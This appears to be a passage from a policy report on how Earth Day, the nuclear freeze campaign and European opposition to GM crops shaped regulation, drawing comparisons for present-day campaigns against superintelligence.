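Nixon and the Senate had both made ambitious proposals before the Earth Day demonstrations, but after Nelson's plan had become national news, so they may have been responding to the crowds they expected. The subcommittee developed the strictest parts of the Act, including the fixed deadlines, that summer. By then Muskie was under other pressures besides Earth Day. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader had publicly attacked his 1967 law, and Muskie believed that the carmakers had lied to him about their efforts to cut pollution.

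Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the movement. He argues that heavily industrial states were already starting to regulate pollution, and wanted federal minimum standards so that less developed states would lose the advantage of laxer rules. States did use lax rules to compete for factories. Ruckelshaus remembered the governor of Alabama advertising for them in Indiana newspapers and promising that they could pour waste into the river. But no senator from the less developed states voted against the law, which is odd if it favoured industrial states at their expense.

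*Every Day is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2021) is the best attempt to isolate the effect of Earth Day. It compares places where it rained on 22 April 1970 with places where it stayed dry. Rain kept some people at home, but whether it fell on that particular day should have had nothing to do with how environmentally minded a community already was. Any differences between the two groups years later were therefore probably due to Earth Day.

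In surveys from 1977 to 1993, people in places where it had rained on Earth Day were more opposed to spending on the environment. The difference was mainly among those who had been under 20 on Earth Day. About four millimetres of extra rain made as much difference as being four years older. Counties where it had rained also had slightly more carbon monoxide in the air over the two decades after Earth Day. Rain on other days that April generally had no such effect.

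Ten millimetres of extra rain on Earth Day was associated with an increase of 0.3 percentage points in the share of babies born with congenital abnormalities in the 1980s, when the usual rate was about 1%. This is hard to believe at face value, because the effect is very large for one day's rain. The finding on attitudes is more plausible, because a memorable day at school could well change how a teenager thinks.

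Hungerman and Moorthy do not estimate Earth Day's effect on federal law, and their method isn't suited to it. The Clean Air Act applied in rainy and dry counties alike, so comparing them cannot show any effect that Earth Day had on Congress. It would also be hard to check whether members from sunnier districts were more likely to support the Act, because only one member of Congress voted against it.

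Congress would probably have passed some air pollution law around 1970 anyway, since it had been passing one every two or three years. Public concern is the best explanation for why the one it did pass was so much stricter, and Earth Day made that concern impossible for politicians to miss. The evidence is circumstantial, but Nixon's instructions to his staff make it fairly strong.

### The ban on DDT

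The campaign against DDT took a different route, through courts and hearings. The founders of the Environmental Defense Fund sued in Suffolk County, New York, with evidence that ospreys there were failing to breed and that their unhatched eggs were heavily contaminated with DDT. EDF's *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar* (1997) traces the national ban to that lawsuit. The examiner at the EPA's hearings, Edmund Sweeney, concluded that DDT's value as a pesticide outweighed its harm to wildlife. Ruckelshaus disagreed and cancelled nearly all uses of DDT in June 1972, with exceptions for public health and a few minor crops. Manufacturers could still export it. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), the industry sued to overturn the order, while environmentalists complained that it did not cover every use.

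By then DDT was already in decline, which made it much easier to restrict. EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) reports that American use had fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, partly because insects had become resistant and better pesticides were available.

### Who stayed away, and who objected

The coalition had gaps. On the evening of Earth Day, the CBS presenter Walter Cronkite described the activists as "predominantly young, predominantly white". The mayor of Gary, Indiana, endorsed the event but feared it would distract the country from the problems of Black and brown Americans. At San Jose State College, students bought a new car and buried it to protest against pollution. Black students condemned the burial as a display of privilege. A civil rights leader in Philadelphia said his members had never seen the polluted streams people were talking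 about, but that he would gladly work on polluted sewers.

Earth Day also had critics on the left and the right. According to McCloskey, members of Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student group, heckled him and Nelson as "fascist pigs". The anti-communist John Birch Society pointed out that 22 April was Lenin's birthday. The Daughters of the American Revolution, a conservative women's organisation, called spending on the environment unnecessary and harmful. Some unions thought that working people had more urgent problems.

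None of these groups came close to stopping the laws. The effect of the objections from Black activists lasted longer, because the movement remained divided between those who wanted to protect nature and those who cared most about pollution in poor neighbourhoods.

### When the costs arrived

In 1970 few voters could see what clean air would cost them. The Senate passed the clean air bill even though carmakers had warned that they would have to shut down. Breakthrough Journal's *Environmental Law After Environmentalism* argues that the early laws met so little resistance because business had not yet organised against them. Companies later copied the lobbying methods that campaigners had invented.

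By the summer of 1973 Muskie was complaining that letters about the car standards had overwhelmed members of Congress. The Congressional Record's *The 1970 Clean Air Act* (1973) contains his account of a national campaign by the car industry to loosen the standards. The EPA had also proposed transport controls for several large cities, so the law now affected motorists as well as manufacturers. A vice-president of General Motors had warned that fitting catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to every 1975 model might stop production completely. Manufacturers introduced converters with the 1975 models, and production continued.

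The Arab oil embargo that autumn gave opponents a better argument. While drivers queued for petrol, a lead processor claimed in full-page newspaper advertisements that the EPA's planned limits on lead in petrol would waste a million barrels of oil a day. The company never substantiated the figure. The EPA nevertheless postponed the final deadline, though it slightly increased the total cut in lead. Many states also gave up their more ambitious plans for reducing emissions.

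Most people had not changed their minds. Across the surveys from 1977 to 1993 that Hungerman and Moorthy used, 62% said the country spent too little on the environment. But fewer people were thinking about the issue, while the companies and regions that bore the costs thought about it constantly. The Senate voted 73 to 7 to amend the Clean Air Act in 1977, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 190*. Congress strengthened the Act again in 1990, by 89 to 10 in the Senate and 401 to 25 in the House, before the lasting partisan split over the environment developed.

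## The campaign to freeze nuclear weapons, 1980–1984

From 1980 to 1984, the campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze made a single demand, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About seven in ten Americans supported a freeze, but the campaign never won one, whereas strict federal laws had followed Earth Day even though its organisers agreed on no demands. The freeze campaigners resembled today's campaigners against superintelligence more closely than the Earth Day crowds did, because they feared for humanity's survival and wanted rival powers to stop building something that each thought it needed.

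### Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, started out as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. According to Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*, a book chapter on the campaign, she learned there that talks on a nuclear test ban had stalled because the Americans insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow only three, and she wondered why they hadn't settled on five.

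By 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. That December, Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a halt if the Soviets had to stop too. In April 1980 her institute and three of the groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She proposed a mutual freeze that each country could verify.

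Under the proposal described in the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, both countries would stop making uranium and plutonium for weapons, stop testing and assembling warheads, and stop testing, producing or deploying missiles and new nuclear bombers. They could still repair existing weapons or replace them with the same type. The ban on tests would also slow the development of new designs, since neither side could rely on a weapon it had never tested. Forsberg was especially worried about a new generation of missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles before launch. In a crisis, a government that expected to lose its missiles might fire them first.

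Earlier treaties had set separate limits for different types of weapon, which left most of the argument to specialists. The "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" said that the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 50,000 nuclear weapons, enough to destroy every city in the northern hemisphere, and planned to build 20,000 more. Supporters of a freeze didn't need technical knowledge to see why stopping might be a sensible first step.

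The campaign also kept its message simple for political reasons. At its first national conference, in March 1981, some activists wanted to oppose militarism and American interventions abroad as well, but the conference decided to keep to the freeze to avoid driving moderates away. Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class", and the organisers put its headquarters in St Louis, far from the established peace groups of the East Coast.

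### From town meetings to Central Park

In November 1980, 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on a freeze supported it. On the same day, the country elected Ronald Reagan, who wanted a large nuclear build-up. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that local enthusiasts had put the question on the ballot before the campaign's leaders were ready.

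New England's town meetings, where residents vote on local business in person, took up the idea next. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont meetings voted for a freeze. Cornwall's meeting considered the proposal between agenda items on a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a car park. In Northfield the proposal lost by one vote, after an opponent said it was "very presumptuous" to advise the president on foreign policy.

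Members of the Reagan administration helped the campaign by talking as if the United States could fight and survive a nuclear war. Local groups also had their own reasons to support a freeze. Campaigners in Lincoln, Nebraska, argued that military spending was taking money from farm programmes. Those in West Virginia, where the Pentagon spent little, said that military spending left the state with fewer jobs.

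On 12 June 1982, people marched from the United Nations to Central Park in New York for what was then the largest political rally in American history. The crowd numbered about 750,000 according to the Macmillan chapter, and nearly a million according to Wittner. The campaign also collected more than 2.3 million signatures.

That November a freeze was on the ballot in nine states, and only Arizona rejected it. With votes in the District of Columbia and dozens of cities and counties as well, it was the largest referendum the country had ever held, and about 60% voted in favour (Jagoda, 1982, *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states*). The freeze won 62% in Oregon, 57% in Michigan and 52% in California (Ballotpedia, *1982 ballot measures*), and 66% in New Jersey (Ballotpedia, *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*). Wisconsin had voted in September, with 76% in favour.

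These votes did not bind the federal government. California's Proposition 12, for example, only required the governor to write a letter to the president and other officials. A local vote on a data centre, by contrast, can sometimes stop it from being built.

Campaigners compromised on the wording of Proposition 12 to win votes. Harold Willens, a millionaire who helped to run the California campaign, had a passage about spending the savings on social programmes removed because polls suggested it might lose nearly 10% of voters. He also added an assurance that the United States would check on the Soviets. The measures in New Jersey and Michigan included a promise to spend the savings at home, and still passed by wider margins than California's. Willens may still have been right, because Reagan and his officials campaigned hard against the measure in California, the president's home state.

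### Churches, unions and former officials

The freeze attracted many organisations that had never taken a position on defence, including national associations of nurses and school administrators. Twenty-five national unions supported it, as did the AFL-CIO, although American labour had generally been hawkish during the Cold War. Former officials also backed it, including William Colby, who had run the CIA, and George Kennan, who had helped design America's Cold War policy. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and at least one legislative chamber in 23 states had endorsed the freeze.

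According to Wittner, every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations supported the freeze. The issue was especially difficult for Catholics because the bishops had said in 1976 that it was wrong even to threaten to attack civilians, and nuclear deterrence seemed to depend on that threat. The bishops drew different conclusions. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) quotes Cardinal Terence Cooke of New York, who told military chaplains in 1981 that the Church found deterrence "morally tolerable" as long as the country sincerely sought a better way.

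In October 1982 a committee of bishops proposed that the Church reject any first use of nuclear weapons and call for a halt to their testing, production and deployment (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, *Nuclear Freeze Issue*, 1982). The bishops approved the final letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, by 238 votes to 9 on 3 May 1983. It kept the call for a halt and accepted deterrence only on strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament. Reagan could not easily portray the bishops as friends of the Soviet Union, because their Church had opposed communism for decades.

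Evangelicals were less committed to either side. In a Gallup poll for the National Association of Evangelicals, most approved of Reagan's nuclear policy but would have supported a freeze under the right conditions (Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues*). On several questions, between a quarter and a third had no opinion. The association's staff thought this was why Reagan agreed to speak at its annual meeting in March 1983.

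### What Reagan offered, and what the House passed

On 10 March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution, and a member from each party did the same in the House. Reagan rejected it and supported a rival resolution under which the United States and the Soviet Union would first reduce their weapons to equal levels and then freeze them. Campaigners called this the "phony freeze". It allowed members of Congress to say they favoured a freeze while voting for new missiles.

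Reagan announced that talks on reducing long-range weapons would open in June 1982. In March 1983 he proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down missiles in flight. He could now promise Americans safety from nuclear attack without trusting the Soviets to stop building weapons.

The White House ran a campaign against the freeze. Robert McFarlane, who led the effort and later became national security adviser, told officials to each make at least four public appearances within thirty days. Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the movement. An FBI report released in March 1983 contradicted him, but 39% of people in a Time poll agreed that foreign Communists had duped the movement's leaders.

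In August 1982 the House rejected the freeze by 204 votes to 202, choosing the resolution Reagan supported instead. The November elections brought in more supporters of a freeze, and on 4 May 1983, the day after the bishops' vote, the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149. Time's *A freeze vote that wasn't* reports that members had debated it for more than 40 hours over seven weeks, and that both sides claimed victory.

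Both sides had reason to claim victory, because opponents had added so many amendments to the House resolution. According to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*, the resolution left the United States free to modernise and deploy weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement. That followed from the demand for a mutual freeze, but it meant that supporting the resolution did not commit anyone to oppose a new weapon. Another amendment would have ended any freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time. Within weeks both chambers approved money for the MX, a large new missile that the freeze campaign opposed. The Senate rejected a freeze in October by 58 votes to 40.

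The vote also followed party lines more closely than public opinion did. Illinois Issues (1983) reported that in the Illinois delegation, Republicans voted against the resolution and all but one Democrat voted for it.

In December 1983 the campaign changed tactics and asked Congress to stop paying for nuclear tests and new missiles as long as the Soviets stopped too. Members could no longer vote for both the freeze and the MX missile, and the freeze lost supporters. Some members had evidently supported the earlier freeze resolution only because it would have no practical effect.

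### Would a freeze have favoured the Soviet Union?

Critics argued that a freeze would make a Soviet lead permanent. According to the Heritage Foundation, the United States had deployed three new or significantly upgraded types of strategic missile since 1971, and the Soviet Union at least nineteen. The Soviets also had some 600 medium-range missiles that could hit America's allies, while the United States had nothing comparable in Europe and a freeze would have stopped it from deploying any. Critics added that the Soviets would have little reason to negotiate reductions afterwards, because they would already have the balance they wanted.

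Supporters of the freeze replied that the two sides were roughly equal overall. The Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles, but the United States had many more long-range bombers and a lead in cruise missiles, and it had more strategic warheads in total, as even the administration's supporters conceded. Each country could also destroy the other many times over, so it was unclear what use a lead would be.

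A subtler objection applied whichever side was ahead. Forsberg's freeze left out air defences and anti-submarine weapons, so the Soviets could have kept improving both while America's bombers and submarine missiles stayed the same. An equal balance at the start might not have lasted. The House tried to fix this by including air defences against nuclear bombers, but that made the freeze harder to negotiate and verify.

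The administration's other main argument was that the Soviets would cheat. Journalists and Congress would probably expose any American violation, but the Soviet government could hide its own. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had promised in March 1982 to stop deploying medium-range missiles in the European part of the Soviet Union. Reagan mocked the promise with the remark "Some freeze!" and said the deployments had continued.

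How much this matters depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. Freeze supporters thought a large secret programme would be easy to spot, because American intelligence knew where the Soviets produced uranium and plutonium and where they built their main missiles. A total ban would also be simpler to check than a limit, because any new missile would break it. A small programme might escape notice, but each side already had between 20,000 and 30,000 warheads, so a hundred secret ones would have added at most half a percent to its arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Verification of a Freeze* (1982) makes the same point about the small value of extra weapons. The argument may not apply to superintelligence, where a single secret project could matter far more than a hundred warheads.

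Supporters had weaker answers on smaller weapons. Many aircraft and cruise missiles could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and inspectors could not easily tell which were which. Even some experts who had trusted the checks in earlier treaties thought a complete freeze would need inspections too intrusive for either government to accept. They expected the negotiations to take years while both countries went on building, and they preferred a narrower agreement that the two countries could reach sooner.

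### Why wide support was not enough

Polls repeatedly showed large majorities for a freeze. An AP/NBC poll in April 1982 found 74% in favour and 18% against, and five polls in 1983 averaged 72% to 20%. However, in a New York Times/CBS poll in June 1982, 72% supported a freeze at existing levels, but only 30% supported one that would give the Soviets an advantage (The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* (1982)). Gallup found that 60% did not trust the Soviets to keep their side of the bargain.

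To weaken support for a freeze, Reagan therefore needed only to persuade people that the Soviets were ahead or would cheat, which many already suspected. The word "mutual" had won over people who would never have supported a freeze by the United States alone, but it also made their support depend on what they thought of the Soviet Union. In September 1983 the Soviets shot down a South Korean airliner, and when they formally proposed a freeze at the United Nations a month later, few Americans paid attention.

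Most supporters also cared more about other things. In October 1982 Gallup's president, Andrew Kohut, said that the economy was a far bigger election issue than the freeze. In a Newsweek poll that month, 61% said they would be more likely to vote against a candidate who opposed a verifiable freeze, but John Isaacs, who was raising money for candidates who backed the freeze, expected only 2 to 5% of people to vote on that issue alone.

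The 1984 presidential election was a clearer test, because the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze and Reagan opposed it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Voter mix is key to Reagan win* (1984), 16% of voters told exit pollsters that the freeze had been on their minds, and two-thirds of them chose Mondale. His lead among them added about 5 points to his national margin, though many of them would have voted for a Democrat anyway. He lost by 18 points. Among Reagan's supporters, 18% cited his enthusiasm for military strength as crucial, so Reagan may have gained as many votes over the arms race as he lost.

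### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' medium-range land-based missiles. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives much of the credit to protesters in America and Europe. George Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, said in 1992, "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd". He credited "peace through strength". On this view, American rearmament forced the Soviets to negotiate. Others think Gorbachev's role was decisive.

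Wittner's best evidence concerns Reagan's first term and comes from the president's own officials, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the protesters' influence. McFarlane said the White House feared losing money for new weapons, and perhaps the 1984 election, because of the freeze campaign. Congress eventually paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles that Reagan wanted. McFarlane recalled that to get money for weapons "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". George Shultz, then secretary of state, said that the difficulty of deploying such missiles made him keener on an agreement to reduce them. This suggests that an American weakness encouraged the talks, which is hard to reconcile with Bush's account. But the campaign was not the only cause of that weakness, since the administration had also struggled to find an acceptable place to put the MX.

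The timing supports a more limited version of Wittner's claim. Reagan had been in office for over a year without opening talks on long-range weapons. In April 1982, a few weeks after the freeze reached Congress, he began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and at the end of May he announced a date for talks. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest can push a government into negotiations. It may make leaders fear losing votes, strengthen their critics in Congress, or provide ideas to officials who already want talks.

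David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) helps explain why this influence didn't last. Reagan had shut moderate arms control experts out of government, and many of them joined the movement to gain leverage. They lent it authority, but they wanted negotiations more than a freeze. Once Reagan was negotiating, they needed the movement less. The National Academies chapter describes the same behaviour in 1982, when some experts who doubted a freeze would work endorsed it to pressure Reagan.

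The American campaign has a weaker claim to credit for the 1987 treaty. The treaty's main idea was the "zero option", under which the Soviets would remove all their medium-range missiles and the United States would not deploy its own. Reagan proposed this in November 1981, four months before the freeze resolution reached Congress, and later said that he had been responding to protests in Europe. A State Department official told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea came from the protesters' banners. But several officials, some of them speaking to Wittner for *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, said that the proposal's designers expected the Soviets to refuse, which would let the United States deploy its missiles.

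The Soviets did refuse, and the first American missiles arrived in Europe at the end of 1983. What followed is the best evidence for the view that rearmament worked. In 1981 the Soviets would not give up missiles they already had in return for a promise not to deploy American ones, but in 1987 both sides had missiles to remove. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and prevented the United States from acquiring any to trade.

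But the breakthrough came in February 1987, more than three years after the American missiles arrived in Europe. Gorbachev, who had taken power in 1985, agreed to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately from Star Wars. Notes from a meeting of the Soviet leadership that month record him describing the offer as a response to "the state of public opinion around the world". Because he said this in private and at the time, it is better evidence than a memoir. In that remark he didn't mention the freeze campaign, which had already dwindled, and he may also have had military or economic motives. But the remark suggests that public opinion affected the treaty through Gorbachev, who listened to Western activists, more than through American voters.

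*Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, by the disarmament group NuclearBan.US, is too harsh in arguing that American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984, given the talks and the cuts to the MX. But Wittner overstates the campaign's success when he says it had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. The United States was then still deploying the Trident II, one of the missiles that a freeze would have stopped. In 2025 the Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* again asked the nuclear powers for a mutual and verifiable halt.

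## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

In the late 1990s a coalition of environmentalists, small farmers, consumer groups and churches helped drive genetically modified (GM) ingredients out of most European supermarkets, and European governments stopped approving new modified crops. American campaigners opposed the same crops with many of the same tactics but achieved much less. The European campaign is a rare case of a broad coalition halting a technology that large companies had already begun to sell. It is also an awkward example for admirers of broad coalitions, because later scientific reviews did not support one of the campaign's main claims, that the food was unsafe.

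### The crops and the evidence on safety

Genetic modification (GM) means changing an organism's genes in the laboratory, often by inserting one from another species. Most GM crops planted in the 1990s had one of two new traits. Herbicide-tolerant soya survives a weedkiller that kills the weeds around it. Bt maize and cotton make an insect-killing protein that originally came from a soil bacterium. Both traits helped farmers but had no benefit that shoppers could see.

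*What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) sets out the objections to genetically modified crops. People feared allergies and long-term poisoning, and worried that the new genes would spread to wild plants and create "superweeds". Some objected to patents that made farmers buy new seed every year, and others thought moving genes between species was wrong in itself.

The US National Academies examined about 900 publications for a 2016 report on genetically modified crops. The report found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than food from conventional ones. It also found no conclusive evidence of environmental damage, although weeds had evolved resistance to herbicides and become a serious problem for farmers. A European Commission review of about 130 research projects concluded in 2010 that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than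 conventional breeding. These findings do not rule out that some future crop could be harmful, and they cannot settle whether patents on seeds are fair.

### How Europe turned against modified food

Schurman and Munro (2006), in *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks*, trace the opposition to genetically modified crops back thirty years, to critics in the United States who objected as soon as the technology appeared. For most of that time, the public in Europe and the United States took little notice.

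In March 1996 British ministers admitted that BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably spread to people through beef, which they had assured the public was safe. The same year, American exporters began shipping mixed modified and ordinary soya beans to Europe. BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification, but it gave people a reason to distrust official assurances about food. A woman in north London said of modified food that year, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry." Shoppers then learned that British supermarkets were already selling processed food containing unlabelled modified soya, as Sociology Lens' *If You Plant It, They Will Come* describes.

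Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth brought large memberships to the campaign, and the Soil Association brought organic farmers. In France, the Confédération Paysanne, a union of small farmers, campaigned first about risk and later about globalisation, according to Heller (2013). Christian Aid, a development charity of the British churches, argued that patented seeds would harm poor farmers abroad. These groups could all oppose the sale of modified food without agreeing on what was wrong with it.

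Campaigners against GM crops did not need huge crowds. *Go Mobilize*, a history of the campaign by a researcher who has joined protests against AI, found no demonstration in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. The nuclear freeze campaign won much less, although it had filled Central Park.

European support for GM food fell in the late 1990s, according to the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, counted people as opponents if they thought GM food was risky, useless and immoral and should not be encouraged. Between 1996 and 1999, opponents rose from 39% to 53% of the "decided public", meaning people who held this view or one of two common favourable ones. But the decided public was only about half of everyone interviewed. Among all respondents, opponents rose from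 20% to 24%, while supporters fell from 32% to 21%. Many former supporters therefore seem to have become unsure rather than hostile.

*Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) shows that opinion also varied widely between countries. The table gives opponents as a share of each country's decided public.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
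| Greece | 51% | 81% | 76% | 88% |
| France | 46% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Germany | 44% | 51% | 52% | 70% |
| Britain | 33% | 53% | 37% | 52% |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | 35% | 52% |
| Spain | 20% | 30% | 26% | 26% |

### Why the supermarkets moved so quickly

In March 1998 Iceland, a British supermarket chain, announced that it would stop using GM ingredients in its own-brand food. Its chief executive was a member of Greenpeace. Iceland was small, with 1.6% of British grocery sales in 2001 according to Owen, but by the end of 1999 every large British chain had made the same promise.

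The supermarket chain Iceland could act alone by changing the recipes of products it already controlled, without a vote or proof of harm. *Farm inputs under pressure from the European food industry* (Levidow and Bijman, 2002) explains that own-brand goods had made all supermarkets more vulnerable, because shops take the blame for what is in products sold under their name.

Iceland's rivals then stood to gain no customers by keeping modified soya, since nobody went shopping for it, and risked losing worried ones. Gaskell found that they withdrew it mainly to protect their competitive position, not because they thought it unsafe. But people in British focus groups took the withdrawal as a sign that they had been eating something unsafe for years.

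Leaving out modified soya was also cheap, because suppliers in Brazil and elsewhere could provide unmodified beans. Retailers from six countries, including Sainsbury's, Carrefour and Migros, set up a consortium to buy them, and most charged shoppers nothing extra. Food manufacturers such as Unilever and Nestlé changed their recipes to keep the supermarkets' business. Farmers outside Europe then avoided some modified crops because they feared European buyers would refuse them, and seed companies, which depended on farmers for their sales, cut back in turn.

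This pressure reached countries where few people had demanded it. Only a quarter of Dutch people who had made up their minds opposed GM food in 1999, but when the largest Dutch retailers asked their suppliers to label GM ingredients that year, most suppliers removed them instead. Three of Spain's largest chains belonged wholly or partly to French retailers, which applied their policy in Spain too. British opposition fell back to 37% by 2002, but shops had no reason to bring the ingredients back.

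The tactic worked less well on animal feed, which uses far more soya and maize than food does. By about 2000, only Britain and France had much feed free of modified grain.

Governments were harder to persuade, because they had to give scientific reasons for a ban and the EU had already approved the soya as safe. Campaigners concentrated on sympathetic countries. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg objected to new crops or asked for more data, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth supplied their officials with papers and experts. One activist said the companies' applications were often sketchy, which made them easy to criticise. By 1998 the requests for more data had stalled the approval system. In June 1999 five governments said they would block any new approvals, and the halt lasted until 2004.

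The political change began before the supermarkets acted. *Go Mobilize* points out that several governments had banned EU-approved crops in 1997, before Iceland's announcement. But the supermarkets removed modified food from their shelves in little more than a year, whereas the European Commission did not propose labels for all food made from modified crops until July 2001.

### Why the same tactics achieved less in America

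GM crops succeeded in the United States even though many Americans opposed GM foods. In January 2001, 58% of adults told the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology (2001) that they opposed bringing GM foods into the food supply. A recent recall of food containing StarLink, a modified maize approved only for animals, may have raised the figure. By September 2006, opposition had fallen to 46%, while support had risen only from 26% to 27%, according to Food Processing's *Consumers Less Uneasy About Biotech Food*.

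These opinions were not very informed. In 2001, 54% had heard little or nothing about GM food. Reason's *Americans Munch Away on Biotech Crops They Say They Oppose* reports that in 2006, 60% said they had never eaten any, although much of the processed food on sale contained ingredients from modified maize and soya. Surveys in 2005 that allow a more direct comparison found that 61% of Americans and 45% of Europeans approved of GM food, under either existing or tighter rules. This difference in opinion is real but small compared with the difference in outcome.

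*Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) compared the British and American campaigns and attributed much of the difference in their results to the structure of the food trade. According to *Reading Summaries (9)* (2017), a blog's summary of the study, the four biggest retailers had 27% of grocery store sales in the United States and more than 70% in Britain. The British figure depends heavily on how the market is defined, since Owen's table gives the top four only about 45% of all grocery sales in 2001. Either way, American campaigners had to persuade many more companies to get the same result. American supermarkets also tended to side with food manufacturers and the biotechnology industry against demands for labels.

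Schurman and Munro also point to culture, saying that Americans trusted regulators and companies more than Europeans did and cared more about price and convenience when they bought food. *Go Mobilize* warns against treating this difference as permanent, because American regulation was more cautious than European regulation from the 1960s to the mid-1980s.

European law also helped campaigners. Since 1990 the EU had required special approval for anything made by genetic modification, so they could hold up every crop by attacking one procedure. American regulators judged each finished product, and no US state had the veto that a group of European governments could exercise. American campaigners also had little time. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by 2000 American farmers were already growing modified varieties on more than half of their soya fields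 and over 70% of their cotton fields.

American campaigners did win where buyers were nervous. Restaurant chains and caterers told farmers they feared campaigns about their french fries, and modified potatoes disappeared. Gerber, Heinz and Frito-Lay dropped modified ingredients in 1999. In May 2004 Monsanto, the largest seller of modified seeds, gave up its plans for modified wheat. RAND's *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004) explains that many farmers had feared they could not sell the wheat in Europe and Japan.

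These exceptions are good evidence for Schurman and Munro's argument about the food trade. Americans had the same culture and regulators when they rejected modified potatoes as when they accepted modified soya. The crops differed in who bought them and how much those buyers feared for their brands. People also eat potatoes and bread directly, while most soya goes to animals or into processed food, where few shoppers notice it.

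*Go Mobilize* argues that similar pressure is unlikely to stop AI development. AI has too many uses for a simple boycott, many people use it for free, and its developers have been willing to lose money for years. People who rely on a chatbot also cannot replace it as easily as shoppers could replace modified soya, which had an identical alternative at the same price.

### The trade ruling, the labelling law and gene editing

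The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged Europe's halt on approvals at the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused undue delay, and that six countries had banned EU-approved crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. The ruling made little practical difference, because approvals had already resumed and trade rules do not require supermarkets to sell modified food. Europe still grows only one modified crop, a Bt maize, on roughly 100,000 hectares, mostly in Spain, while the United States grows modified crops on more than 70 million hectares.

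American campaigners turned to labels, which most of the public seemed to want. In 2001, 75% said it was important to know whether a product contained modified ingredients. *Biotechnology activism is dead; long live biotechnology activism!* (Pechlaner, 2023) describes a movement that reinvented itself after each setback, with methods that ranged from local bans to independent testing. Vermont's law requiring labels took effect in July 2016. Within weeks, Congress passed a national labelling law that overrode, or preempted, Vermont's. Campaigners had won mandatory disclosure, but companies could provide it through a code that shoppers had to scan with a phone, which many would never do.

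In June 2026 the EU relaxed its rules for newer gene-editing methods, which can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. According to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026), plants with changes that could have come from conventional breeding will follow a simplified procedure, while those with more complex changes will stay under the existing rules for modified crops. The dispute started in the 1990s over plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, and *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (Europe Sun) reports that plants with these traits cannot follow the simplified procedure.

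The regulation came into force on 16 July, but most of it will apply only after two years (Brunton 2026, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*). Seeds in the easier category will need a label, but food made from the plants will not. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against modified crops, reports in *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* that Slovakia and a group led by a German organic plant breeder have asked the EU's courts to strike the regulation down.

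### Consent, or a useful technology blocked?

The best defence of the European campaign is that people had a right to know what they were eating and to refuse it. Gaskell concluded that the lack of labels, and therefore of choice, was the crucial concern about GM food. Europeans strongly supported the use of biotechnology in medicine, so they were not hostile to it in general. Levidow and Bijman describe shoppers as "voting" with their purchases because they had no clear democratic way to decide on the technology. After BSE, it was also reasonable to want more than a minister's assurance that the food was safe. In 1998 farmers had been growing these crops on a large scale for only about two years, and the large safety reviews came years later.

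An earlier product suggests that shoppers might have accepted genetically modified food if they had been told about it. In the mid-1990s, the company Zeneca sold tomato paste in Britain in cans clearly labelled as made from genetically altered tomatoes, and it sold well. Shoppers later rebelled over genetically modified soya that they hadn't been told about.

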